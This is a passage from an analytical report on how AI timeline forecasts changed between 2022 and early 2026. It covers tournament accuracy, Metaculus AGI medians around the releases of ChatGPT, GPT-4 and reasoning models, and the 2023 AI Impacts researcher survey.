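For the three test scores, the percentages are presumably the chance forecasters gave to a result at least as high as the real one, since the chance of any exact score would be close to zero. If so, they should average about 50% over many questions when forecasters are well calibrated, because results would then land in the upper tenth of a forecaster's curve a tenth of the time, in the upper half 50% of the time, and so on. Both groups were well below 50%, and the superforecasters were lowest.

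With only four questions, bad luck might explain these averages. If the four outcomes were independent, a calibrated forecaster would average 9.7% or less about once in a thousand tries, and 24.6% or less about once in 25. (The chance that four independent figures spread evenly between 0 and 1 sum to at most s, for s up to 1, is s⁴/24.) But the same improvement in language models lay behind all four results. If they amount to a single surprise, the chances are closer to one in ten and one in four. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the superforecasters' result unless the four outcomes were very closely linked, but the experts' result might just be moderately bad luck.

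Although the experts were more accurate on AI, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

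The climate questions help explain why the lead disappeared. Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, and experts overestimated it more than superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts had also expected faster progress in AI than superforecasters had, which made them less wrong on those questions. Their better AI forecasts may reflect real knowledge of the field, or just a tendency among specialists to expect a lot from their own field.

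The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule but not that it beat trend extrapolation. The institute attributes the rules' success partly to the choice of questions, many of which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A no-change rule that does well on nuclear weapons would have done terribly on the MATH benchmark, so the overall ranking doesn't show which method suits AI.

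The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to decide whose long-run forecasts to trust more. But the correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Someone who gave the Olympiad result a 2% chance was wrong about the pace of AI in mathematics, but is not necessarily wrong about extinction. The test also had little power to detect a link specific to AI, because only some of the 38 questions were about AI.

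### What forecasters could have known in October 2022

One defense of the superforecasters is that they answered with the information they had. The tournament closed more than four months before GPT-4 was released and almost three years before the Olympiad result. Many participants would surely have raised their forecasts if the questions had stayed open. On this view, the low percentages reflect how surprising the next few years were and are weak evidence about the forecasters themselves.

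The objection is that much of the trend was already visible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, started a contest in mid-2021 in which professional forecasters predicted scores on MATH and MMLU. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the results on benchmarks such as MATH were so high that the forecasters had given them very little probability. The first of these surprises came at the end of June 2022, when Google published Minerva, a language model that solved about half of the MATH problems. The best earlier published result was about 7%. Tournament participants had four months left to take account of Minerva.

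Some participants evidently knew that forecasts had been running behind. According to Hadshar's summary of the teams' written arguments, some argued for early dates because recent progress had been faster than predicted and other forecasts had recently moved earlier. Others replied that this reasoning relied too heavily on the recent past and neglected the longer view. So the participants had the evidence but disagreed about how much weight to give it. Metaculus forecasters, who had the same public record in October 2022, gave the much earlier dates of 2028 and 2040 on the same day. Nobody can yet say whether those dates are more accurate.

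The forecasts of spending point the same way. The superforecasters' forecasts in the tournament implied that the cost of the largest training runs would grow by 6% to 11% a year, and the experts' implied 6% to 20%, while Epoch's range was 34% to 91%. The tournament's figures cover a different period, 2024 to 2050, and no one expects spending to grow by half every year for that long. But a slowdown in the 2040s can't explain the low starting point for 2024.

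The Olympiad forecast is easier to defend. Solving half of a set of problems with short final answers is much easier than writing complete proofs at the level of the world's best students, and even the AI experts gave an Olympiad gold only an 8.6% chance. On MATH and MMLU, the experts gave the actual results more than twice the probability that the superforecasters did, with the same information. This suggests that the forecasters underweighted a visible trend on the exam-style tests, but that the Olympiad gold was a surprise. Forecasters can avoid such misses. For 2025, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were close to the results on most benchmarks, though 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity one.

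Hadshar's post appeared on 21 July 2023, almost nine months after the forecasts closed and four months after GPT-4 was released. A reader that summer could easily have mistaken 2060 for the superforecasters' current opinion, although they had made that forecast before either ChatGPT or GPT-4 came out.

### Asking the participants again

The closest thing to a second measurement of their forecasts is a survey the institute gave participants between November 2022 and February 2023. ChatGPT came out during the survey, so some people probably answered before its release and others after. The institute paid no rewards for accuracy this time, and participants did not discuss their answers.

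Most of the AI questions were new. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound change. The median superforecaster gave it a 13% chance by 2070, and AI experts gave it 20%. This event was more demanding than the one in the tournament, so the numbers don't mean that forecasters had pushed back their dates. One question that appeared in both the tournament and the survey was whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, a common marker of transformative AI.

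| Chance of growth above 15% in a year by 2100 | Tournament | Survey afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34 people) | 3% (78 people) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10 people) | 10% (58 people) |
| AI experts | 25% (5 people) | 5% (23 people) |

The last row shows the AI experts' figure for explosive growth falling just as ChatGPT arrived. The fall may come entirely from the change of sample, because at least 18 of the 23 experts had not answered the question the first time. The superforecasters' figure hardly moved, and at least 44 of the 78 were also new to the question.

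The survey's answers were also inconsistent with each other by more than that. The superforecasters gave the same 15% growth a 3.8% chance by 2070 but a 3% chance by 2100, although the chance by the later date can't be lower. Only about 26% of them gave AGI at least an even chance by 2070, but about 38% agreed that it would arise within the next 50 years. Because the answers depended so much on how the institute put the question, a modest effect of ChatGPT could have gone unnoticed.

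There appears to have been no full re-survey of the 169 participants. An EA Forum post describes a later study by the institute with 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the probability at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The institute had them look for the questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds, to find out what kind of news might persuade them where argument had not. In a piece written with the institute, Morris lists another round of the tournament among its research plans. The institute has since started its monthly panel, which has its own members and questions.

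The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. If he has, the superforecasters' 1% forecast will score very badly. If he hasn't, a 1% forecast will score only slightly better than a 9% one, with Brier scores (the squared difference between forecast and outcome) of 0.0001 and 0.0081.

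## ChatGPT and GPT-4: the platforms and the October 2023 survey

Only the forecasting platforms could record reactions to ChatGPT immediately. The table lists forecasts from the two Metaculus AGI questions, with their dates, around the releases of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4 on 14 March 2023.

| Day of the reading | Question 3479 (weak) | Time remaining | Question 5121 (strict) | Time remaining |
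|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 2022 | 21 March 2029 | 6.7 years | no reading | |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 5 to 6 years | 2040 | 17 to 18 years |
| November 2022 | no reading | | 2040 | 17 to 18 years |
| 9 December 2022 (9 days after ChatGPT) | 30 October 2027 | 4.9 years | no reading | |
| 24 March 2023 (10 days after GPT-4) | around mid-2025 | "a little over two years" | around 2033 | about 10 years |
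| Between 22 March and 18 July 2023 | January 2026 | 2.5 to 2.8 years | October 2031 | 8.2 to 8.6 years |

The December value comes from New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer [October 30, 2027]* (2022), the blogger's log that also supplied the summer values. Hadshar gives the October values and Chris_Leong those of 24 March. The November value comes from an article that Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, wrote that month. The World Economic Forum republished it in February 2023 as *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023), and the value was already out of date by the time most people could have read it.

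The last row comes from an undated article in The Decoder. It was published no earlier than 22 March 2023, the date of a paper it mentions, and no later than 18 July, when a Lifeboat Foundation blog reposted it. The table has no value for October 2023 or the end of that year, so any comparison with the researchers' survey has to use the spring readings.

### The first nine days after ChatGPT

The weak date came forward by about 17 months between 3 July and 9 December 2022. New Savanna's guess that evening was that ChatGPT had moved the date little, if at all. The October reading supports that guess. By 31 October the median was already earlier than 2029, so at least 11 weeks of the change came before ChatGPT. At most 14 months of it came after 31 October, and that period includes all of November.

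A steady drift would explain the readings just as well as a jump at the end of November, though the real path was surely less smooth. Over the 159 days from 3 July to 9 December, the forecast date moved earlier by 508 days, or 3.2 days per day. At that constant pace, the forecast on 31 October would have been the beginning of March 2028, which agrees with the recorded 2028. It would then have moved about a month earlier in the nine days after ChatGPT's release.

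Nine days is long enough for a large reaction to appear, since the same median had moved by five months in an afternoon in April 2022. A likely reason for the weak response is that people who followed the field closely learned little from ChatGPT about what language models could do. OpenAI had built it from the GPT-3.5 series, and developers had been able to use closely related models for months. The main change was that anyone could now talk to one for free.

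One commenter under Chris_Leong's post thought this access was itself important evidence. The commenter argued that before a public release, news about AGI had the same breathless tone as cryptocurrency scams, and that people could only tell something that worked, like GPT-4, from something that didn't, like IBM's Watson, by using it directly. If so, a person could reasonably revise a forecast after trying ChatGPT even though the underlying model was months old. The argument is strongest for people who had never used a language model, which probably excludes regular forecasters on an AGI question but may include people who joined the question that winter.

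### From December to GPT-4

By 24 March 2023, the weak date had moved to around mid-2025. If "a little over two years" means between two and two and a half years, the date moved 25 to 31 months earlier in 105 days. That is seven to nine days for every day that passed, more than twice the pace of the second half of 2022. At the old pace, the date would have reached only late November 2026 by then, 14 to 20 months later than it actually was.

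Those 14 to 20 months are the best available estimate of the extra movement during the winter, but the baseline is debatable because it assumes that the old drift would have continued. Forecasters who knew in December that their date would be a year earlier by March should have moved it then, so they should not have planned for more drift. If we assume no drift, the whole 25 to 31 months needs an explanation. The statistical tests later in this report examine whether such drift shows irrational updating.

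GPT-4 can't have caused the whole fall, because it had been out for only ten days by the second reading. In the three and a half months between the two readings, ChatGPT became famous, Microsoft put a chatbot into its search engine Bing, and Google announced a rival called Bard. Without a reading from early March, we can't tell whether the fall was nearly complete before GPT-4's release or happened mostly in the ten days after it.

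The only dated forecast from this gap comes from Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record on short-run questions. On 21 January 2023, eight of its members put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31%, and the years by which they gave it a 50% chance averaged 2041. The team's previous estimate had been only 32% by late 2042. Samotsvety attributed the change to having spent more time thinking about the subject, hands-on use of the latest systems, and news such as Microsoft's talks about investing more in OpenAI.

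GPT-4 did bear directly on the weak question. On the EA Forum copy of Chris_Leong's post, a reader asked why anyone was still forecasting weak AGI when Microsoft's researchers had seen "sparks" of the real thing. Erich_Grunewald replied that the question is really about a fixed list of tests, which a single system has to pass:

- a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an old chatbot competition
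- at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to
- a score in the top quarter on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and after training on fewer than ten such exams
- exploring all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on SAT mathematics, where 600 would have been enough in 2016, and 87.5% on a large set of Winograd-style problems. OpenAI did not show that GPT-4 met the question's conditions about images and training data. Still, the scores gave anyone who had doubted that language models would soon pass those two tests good reason to move their date earlier. There was no such evidence from GPT-4 about the video game.

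The strict date also moved over the winter, from 2040 to about 2033. This goes against the suggestion by dsj, one of the commenters who had argued over when the date began to fall, that it had been fairly flat since early 2022. Still, most of the fall came before ChatGPT. The date fell by nearly 26 years between the end of March 2022 and The Decoder's reading, from mid-2057 to October 2031, and about 17 years of that drop came before November 2022.

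The revisions before and after ChatGPT are closer in size when measured as a share of the time remaining. The strict forecast halved from 35 years to about 17.5 between March and October 2022, before ChatGPT, and roughly halved again afterwards, to between eight and nine years by the time of The Decoder's article. The weak forecast also roughly halved twice, first in April 2022 and then between December and March. The second halving moved the date by only two or three years, compared with ten the previous spring, but it was a bigger change of view than it looks because the date was only five years away.

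### Did the winter's move reverse?

In a March 2023 comment on Chris_Leong's post, titotal predicted that there would be no AGI within ten years and that an AI bubble, like the dot-com one, would burst once people found that deep learning fails in fields without huge datasets. If forecasters had been caught up in such a bubble, their forecast dates should have moved later as the excitement faded.

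Forecasters may have reversed a little of their earlier revision on the weak question. The Decoder reported a forecast of January 2026, which is four to ten months later than the forecast on 24 March. If the article came out after that day, forecasters had undone between about 15% and 30% of the fall since December. But they did not move their dates later on both questions, since the strict question's date was a year or two earlier in the article than on 24 March. Part of both differences may come from the rounding in "a little over two years" and "about ten".

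The forecasts on the two questions needn't move together, since their forecasters only partly overlap. Another commenter under Chris_Leong's post, Christopher King, noticed that forecasters on a third Metaculus question put the time from weak AGI to superintelligence at 42.6 months. AGI should come no later than superintelligence, so the two AGI dates should have been at most 42.6 months apart, but they were almost eight years apart. Replies to *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a post about a similar mismatch, suggested that different people forecast on each question, that some forget to update, and that the difference between two medians needn't equal the median difference.

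An example shows how the last suggestion could be true. Suppose three futures are equally likely, with weak and strict AGI arriving in 2024 and 2033, in 2025 and 2028, or in 2037 and 2040. The median dates are 2025 for weak AGI and 2033 for strict AGI, eight years apart. But the gaps within each future are nine, three and three years, so the median gap is three years. King's numbers could therefore come from one coherent set of beliefs, although forgetful forecasters seem at least as likely an explanation.

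Manifold's data can't show whether there was a reversal, because its most relevant market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, has no dated price history. When its creator opened the market, on an unrecorded date, Metaculus's forecast date for weak AGI was 18 October 2025, which implies slightly more than a 50% chance by the end of that year. The market price was later 29%. Forecasters may have become more sceptical in between, or Manifold's traders may always have been more sceptical than Metaculus's forecasters. The market's rules also differ from Metaculus's because they require industry experts to agree that weak AGI has arrived. One trader who bet on NO cited *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a single system.

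### Old forecasters or new ones

The number of forecasters on the weak question more than doubled between April 2022 and The Decoder's article, from 354 to 747. That is an average of 26 to 35 new forecasters a month, depending on when the article came out. From then until the end of August 2025, when the count stood at 1,674, the average was 32 to 36 a month. So the period around the two releases did not bring in new forecasters unusually fast on average. Without a count from the winter, we can't tell whether ChatGPT drew them in, and there could still have been a burst in December or March.

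The newcomers could easily have moved the median. Under the Metaculus weighting formula, the newest 36 of 747 forecasts carry half the total weight, and the newest 393, equal to the number of forecasters who had joined since April 2022, carry more than 99.9%. But, as in April 2022, the published median doesn't show whether it was moved by newcomers or by long-standing members who came back to update.

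### The October 2023 survey

AI Impacts sent its first invitations on 11 October 2023 and closed the survey on 24 October. Of the 2,778 respondents, 1,714 answered the HLMI question, compared with 461 in 2022, and 774 answered the FAOL question, compared with 202 in 2022. As before, AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The results below come from Grace and colleagues, with the number of years from the survey to each date in brackets.

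| Forecast | 2022 survey | 2023 survey | Change in the date | Fall in time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2060 (38 years) | 2047 (24 years) | 13 years earlier | 37% |
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2029 (7 years) | 2027 (4 years) | 2 years earlier | 43% |
| 50% chance of FAOL | 2164 (142 years) | 2116 (93 years) | 48 years earlier | 35% |
| 10% chance of FAOL | 2050 (28 years) | 2037 (14 years) | 13 years earlier | 50% |

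In the six years before 2022, the HLMI date had moved by only one year. If the chance of HLMI arriving is the same every year, the new forecast implies a yearly chance of about 2.8%, up from 1.8%. The FAOL date had moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, so more than half of the 48-year change only reversed that shift. The 10% date for FAOL, 2037, was still a year later than in 2016.

### Why one date moved 13 years and the other 48

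Each question lost a little over a third of its remaining time, so the two changes are almost the same in proportion. They differ so much in years because the curves have different shapes. In 2022, the average HLMI curve took 31 years to climb from 10% to 50%, while the FAOL curve took 114 years, or 3.7 times as long. If respondents become ten percentage points more confident at every date, the 50% point moves about eight years earlier on a curve as steep as HLMI's and about 28 years earlier on one as steep as FAOL's. Multiplying the 13-year change for HLMI by 3.7 gives 48 years, the change for FAOL. This method is too rough to expect such a close match, since the curves aren't straight lines, but it shows that the FAOL respondents need not have changed their minds any more than the HLMI respondents did.

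The 69-year gap between the two dates is harder to explain. In *AI Impacts Survey*, a review of the results, the blogger Zvi called the contrast senseless, since machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. He advised treating the HLMI answer as what the researchers think and using the FAOL answer only for comparison with past and future answers to similar wording, which is how it is used here.

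Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap, but the two questions differ in more than their definitions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The FAOL question came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs. Respondents may also have been thinking of physical work, or of workers actually being replaced, although the instructions told them to consider only what was feasible. Physical work can't be the whole explanation, because when Grace and colleagues sorted the jobs people had named into categories, the largest was computer and mathematical work, with 91 answers.

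A later reanalysis by AI Impacts, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations and showing how widely individual forecasts vary. *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* similarly proposes summarising the forecasts as a range, with full automation most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. The 2047 date that most people quote is earlier than that range. It is useful for measuring change because AI Impacts calculated the 2022 figure in the same way, but it is a poor summary of when researchers expect machines to be able to do all human work.

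### The narrow milestones

Respondents also estimated when 39 specific tasks would become feasible for AI, meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could achieve them within a year if it chose to. They gave all but six tasks at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. The six exceptions included installing the wiring in a new house (17 years), writing a machine learning paper good enough for a leading conference (19 years) and solving a famous open problem in mathematics (27 years).

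Thirty-two of the tasks had also been in the 2022 survey. Respondents gave earlier dates for 21 of them and later dates for 11, and the average date moved one year earlier. The date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but most of these tasks were expected within about a decade, so their dates had less room to move earlier.

A few of the expected dates moved much earlier. AI Impacts reports that respondents expected machines to be able to do an AI researcher's whole job a quarter of a century sooner than respondents to the 2022 survey had. It also reports that the expected time until an AI could write a *New York Times* bestseller fell by more than half, which moved the date to about 2030.

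Grace and colleagues tested each of the 32 changes, using the half of the sample that had named years for given probabilities. Seven were statistically significant, all towards less time remaining, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. But the test compares estimates of the years remaining, and at least fourteen months had passed between the surveys, so the estimates would have fallen by more than a year even if every researcher had kept the same date in mind. Allowing for that, only the bestseller task clearly has an earlier date, because its confidence interval (2.4 to 9.7 years) is the only one of the 32 that lies entirely above fourteen months.

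The most surprising case is the high school history essay, a task people associated with ChatGPT almost from its first week. The expected time until an AI could write one that earned a high grade and got past plagiarism detectors fell by only 1.2 years, roughly the time that had passed between the surveys. A commenter on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had complained that the researchers surveyed in 2022 put several milestones five years away that ChatGPT reached within months. The researchers surveyed in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, seem not to have thought AI could already do the essay task either. Some may have doubted that AI could get past plagiarism detectors, but it is odd that the average date for beating humans at everything moved 13 years while the date for a school essay hardly moved.

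The forecasts for individual jobs show a clearer pattern. In the same half of the sample, the predicted time until machines could do an AI researcher's job fell by 22 years, while the figure for truck drivers did not change. General excitement about AI should have shortened both. The difference suggests that respondents were reacting specifically to progress in language and code, although the publicity in 2023 was also mostly about language and code.

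Over the longer run, however, most milestone forecasts moved later. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, respondents in the later surveys put 15 at a later date, while in the 2019 survey 13 of 18 had moved earlier. This weakens the idea that researchers steadily brought their milestone dates forward as language models improved. Some of the delay is unavoidable, because respondents in October 2023 couldn't forecast a date that had already passed. If the first respondents expected a task by 2021, its date could only move later, even for someone who thought that AI had already achieved it.

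### Is the change real?

AI Impacts surveyed different groups of people in 2022 and 2023, so the 2023 respondents might simply have been more optimistic about AI. The most obvious difference between the groups is that the 2022 survey covered researchers who had published at two venues, NeurIPS and ICML, while the 2023 survey covered six venues. Grace and colleagues looked only at the 2023 respondents from the original two venues and found that their opinions were very similar to those of the whole sample. The extra venues therefore can't explain much of the change.

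Chance is also an unlikely explanation. The researchers used Yuen's test, which compares averages after removing the most extreme answers from both ends. Ordinary averages would be useless here because the team recorded answers of "never" as 100 million years. The predicted time remaining until HLMI fell by 12.5 years, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4. For FAOL it fell by 37.5 years, with an interval from 13 to 62. Subtracting the fourteen months makes little difference to either result.

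The change also appears under both ways of asking about HLMI. The forecast time remaining fell from 29 years in 2022 to 17 in 2023 among people who named years for given probabilities, and from 46 to 34 among those who gave probabilities for given years. The two wordings still give answers 17 years apart, which is more than the whole revision, so the level of the forecast remains very uncertain. But both answers fell by 12 years, as we would expect if opinion had really changed.

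The change in where respondents came from was too small to explain the shift in the forecast. In 2023, respondents whose first degree was from Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else. Moving the forecast by roughly 11 years would therefore have required the survey to go from no such respondents to only such respondents, and the actual change in the sample was nowhere near that large.

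ChatGPT may also have changed who responded to the survey. Grace and colleagues compared 369 people who responded with 589 who didn't. Researchers in industry were only 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. These imbalances affect the revision only if they changed between surveys. The invitations described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, which made it harder for enthusiasts to select themselves. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive.

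Only the respondents' dates changed much between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the stability of their other answers is the best evidence against explaining the shift by a changed sample or a general mood. In both years, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when the question mentioned a loss of control. The median answers about whether progress would explode after HLMI were also identical. Between the two surveys, thousands of people had signed open letters about the dangers of AI, and newspapers had covered them for months. If researchers had mainly been reacting to the headlines, their estimates of the danger should have risen.

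Their own experience of research offers less support. In 2023, 60% said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time in it than in the first, compared with 56% in 2022 and 67% in 2016. The rise since 2022 was small, perhaps because many of them work on vision, robotics or theory and, like the public, saw ChatGPT as progress in someone else's field.

Together, these checks make it very likely that opinion among AI researchers really moved towards earlier dates between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, by about a decade for HLMI. Asking the same people twice would have been stronger evidence.

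### The lags, and how far each source had moved

| Step | After ChatGPT | After GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus forecasters could respond | same day | same day |
| First dated Metaculus reading | 9 days | 10 days |
| Samotsvety's forecast | 52 days | made before GPT-4 |
| First AI Impacts invitations | 315 days | 211 days |
| AI Impacts survey closed | 328 days | 224 days |
| Preprint with the results | 13 to 14 months | about 10 months |
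| Journal version | about 35 months | about 31 months |

The survey took place about 11 months after ChatGPT's release and seven months after GPT-4's. The results came out almost three months later, in January 2024. The peer-reviewed version of Grace and colleagues' paper followed in October 2025, two years after the last response.

The researchers' revisions came later but were no smaller. The next table compares the changes, using The Decoder's values as the last Metaculus readings before the survey.

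| Question | From | To | Change in the date | Fall in time remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus 3479 (weak) | 3 July 2022 | spring or early summer 2023 | 3.2 years earlier | about 60% |
| Metaculus 5121 (strict) | 31 October 2022 | spring or early summer 2023 | 8 to 9 years earlier | a little over 50% |
| AI Impacts, HLMI | summer 2022 | October 2023 | 13 years earlier | 37% |
| AI Impacts, FAOL | summer 2022 | October 2023 | 48 years earlier | 35% |

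The researchers moved their forecasts by the most years, but the Metaculus crowd moved its forecasts by the largest share of the time remaining. The share is the fairer measure when one date is five years away and the other is a century away. Both comparisons are inexact because the strict question's first reading came almost three months after the 2022 survey closed, and the Metaculus dates may have shifted again before October 2023.

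The difference in timing matters more than the difference in size. On the strict question, Metaculus forecasters made about two thirds of their revision between March and October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The surveyed researchers saw the same papers that spring, but in the summer they gave almost the same HLMI date as respondents had in 2016. Their 13-year revision may therefore include a late response to the systems of spring 2022, as well as to ChatGPT and GPT-4. A survey in December 2022 could have separated the two responses.

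The revision narrowed the gap between the groups from 20 years to about 16. In the second half of 2022, the HLMI date was 2060 and the strict Metaculus date was 2040. A year later, the dates were 2047 and 2031. Some gap is reasonable because HLMI is the more demanding event.

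## Reasoning models: earlier dates, then later ones, September 2024 to January 2026

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem in many written steps before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming, and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

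OpenAI released the first widely available reasoning model, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. On 20 December it announced results from a much stronger successor, o3, which the public could not yet use. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a comparable model called R1 for anyone to download on 20 January 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Many people who follow AI moved their AGI dates earlier near the start of this period, then later again before it ended. The weak Metaculus date had moved in a similar way in 2020 and 2021, but few people were forecasting then and hardly anyone tried to explain it. The more recent changes have a detailed explanation that can be tested.

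### The Metaculus dates

The last column of the table subtracts the time that passed between readings from the delay in the median date.

| Day of the reading | Question | Median date | Time remaining | Delay since the previous reading | Delay beyond the passing of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 5121 (strict) | July 2031 | 6.5 years | | |
| 9 August 2025 | 5121 (strict) | July 2032 | 6.9 years | 12 months | 5 months |
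| 4 November 2025 | 5121 (strict) | June 2033 | 7.6 years | 11 months | 8 months |
| Turn of the year 2025–26 | 5121 (strict) | about November 2033 | 7.9 years | 5 months | 3 months |
| 31 August 2025 | 3479 (weak) | April 2027 | 1.6 years | | |
| 4 November 2025 | 3479 (weak) | November 2027 | 2.0 years | 7 months | 5 months |

The first and last strict dates appear in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), a podcast episode by Rob Wiblin of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Wiblin calls the change a two-and-a-half-year extension, though the months he names are 28 apart. If forecasters assume a constant yearly chance of AGI, 12 of those 28 months reflect only the passing of time, and the other 16 (57%) are a real lengthening of timelines. The 16 months become 15 if Wiblin looked up the last value on the day he recorded, 29 January 2026. For forecasters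 who expect AGI at a fixed point, all 28 months are a real lengthening.

Assuming the same chance of AGI every year, the strict forecast fell from about 10.1% a year to 8.4%. On that assumption, the chance of AGI before 2033 was 57% at the start of 2025 and 46% a year later. About five points of that eleven-point drop came from a year passing without AGI, and the other six came from forecasters lowering the yearly chance.

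If "the start of 2025" means 1 January, the first reading came 12 days after the o3 announcement and 111 days after o1-preview. The August reading came two days after GPT-5 and 201 days after R1. These were the first readings after o1-preview and R1, and they came far too late to isolate the effect of either.

The weak question's date moved proportionally more than the strict one's. Its time remaining grew by about a quarter in 65 days, while the strict question's grew by a tenth between 9 August and 4 November. Because the weak question has so little time left, practical matters have a large effect on its date. Someone has to put a single system through all the question's tests and publish the results. Forecasters may have pushed the date back partly because no company seemed interested in doing that, and a delay for that reason would be little evidence about the pace of AI. In the spring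 or early summer of 2023 the median was January 2026, but the question was still open when that month arrived.

### How far the mood outran the median

According to Wiblin, short timelines spread widely through the AI world in late 2024 and early 2025, and then forecasts shifted to dates later than those given before reasoning models existed. His examples of short timelines come mostly from executives. In January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI said that his company knew how to build AGI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought AGI was probably three to five years away, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that a "country of geniuses in a data centre" was quite likely within two or three years.

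Altman's remark contains no date. The dates in the other two range from 2027 to about the beginning of 2030, while the strict Metaculus median was July 2031. The predicted events differ, and executives of AI companies have commercial reasons to sound optimistic, so their statements are a poor guide to what independent forecasters believed.

Wiblin also credits *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which companies fully automate AI research in 2027 and an "intelligence explosion" follows. He points out that its writers did not expect a superhuman AI programmer until a year and a half after the date in their story. Readers who took the title as a forecast therefore expected faster progress than the writers did.

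The Metaculus median shows a much smaller contraction. The last dated strict reading before reasoning models was October 2031, from the spring or early summer of 2023. By the start of 2025, after o1-preview and o3, the date had moved three months earlier, to July 2031. The time remaining had fallen by between a fifth and a quarter, mostly because 18 to 21 months had passed. These readings may miss a larger fall. The date could have drifted later during 2024 and moved earlier again in the autumn, or it could have moved to well before July 2031 in the spring of 2025, after R1 and *AI 2027*, and returned by August.

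The claim that forecasts ended up later than before reasoning models also needs correcting for the passing of time. Nearly 16 months passed between the release of o1-preview and the start of 2026. If a forecaster assumed a constant yearly chance of the event happening, raised it after o3 and then lowered it to its old value, their forecast date would end up nearly 16 months later, even though they were no more pessimistic than before.

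At the turn of 2026, the median on the strict question was November 2033, 7.9 years away. When OpenAI released o1-preview, a date equally far away would have been about July 2032. If that was the median on the release day, forecasters had returned to their starting point by the turn of 2026. If the median was earlier, they finished more pessimistic than they had been before reasoning models, and if it was later, they kept some of their optimism. The 2023 reading, which was 8.2 to 8.6 years away, slightly favours a later median, but it was taken more than a year before o1-preview.

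The 2025 shift to later dates was modest compared with the question's earlier revisions. The time remaining in the strict forecast halved between March and October 2022 and roughly halved again over the following winter. In 2025 it grew by a fifth. Wiblin himself calls the extension a fair reflection of the industry's mood and "not cataclysmic", a more sober description than "blowing out".

### Wiblin's explanation

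He writes that people in the industry had expected training on checkable problems to also make models better at messy tasks whose results are hard to verify. They expected this because training models to follow instructions had improved them at almost everything users asked for. But as 2025 went on, he says, the reasoning models got much better at mathematics, logic and code, but they still could not book a flight or organise an event.

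A senior employee of an AI company told Wiblin that this had lengthened his timeline, because it closed off one route to unexpectedly fast progress. He is only one unnamed person, but any forecaster who had put some probability on an early arrival by that route had to move it to later dates once the route seemed closed.

Reasoning models improved because they reasoned better and because their developers gave them much more time to think, and at first outsiders found it hard to separate the two effects. Wiblin says that more than two thirds of the gain now appears to have come from the extra thinking time, and he names the philosopher Toby Ord's work as the best public analysis. Companies could afford to go from almost no thinking to about a minute per question, but the world does not have enough chips to increase that to ten minutes and then a hundred for ordinary use, so this part of the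 gain was largely a one-off.

The same objection applies to a chart by METR, which measures the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. The tasks have grown exponentially longer, but according to Wiblin the cost of running the systems has also risen exponentially. In some cases an AI agent's work costs hundreds of dollars an hour, about as much as a human engineer's.

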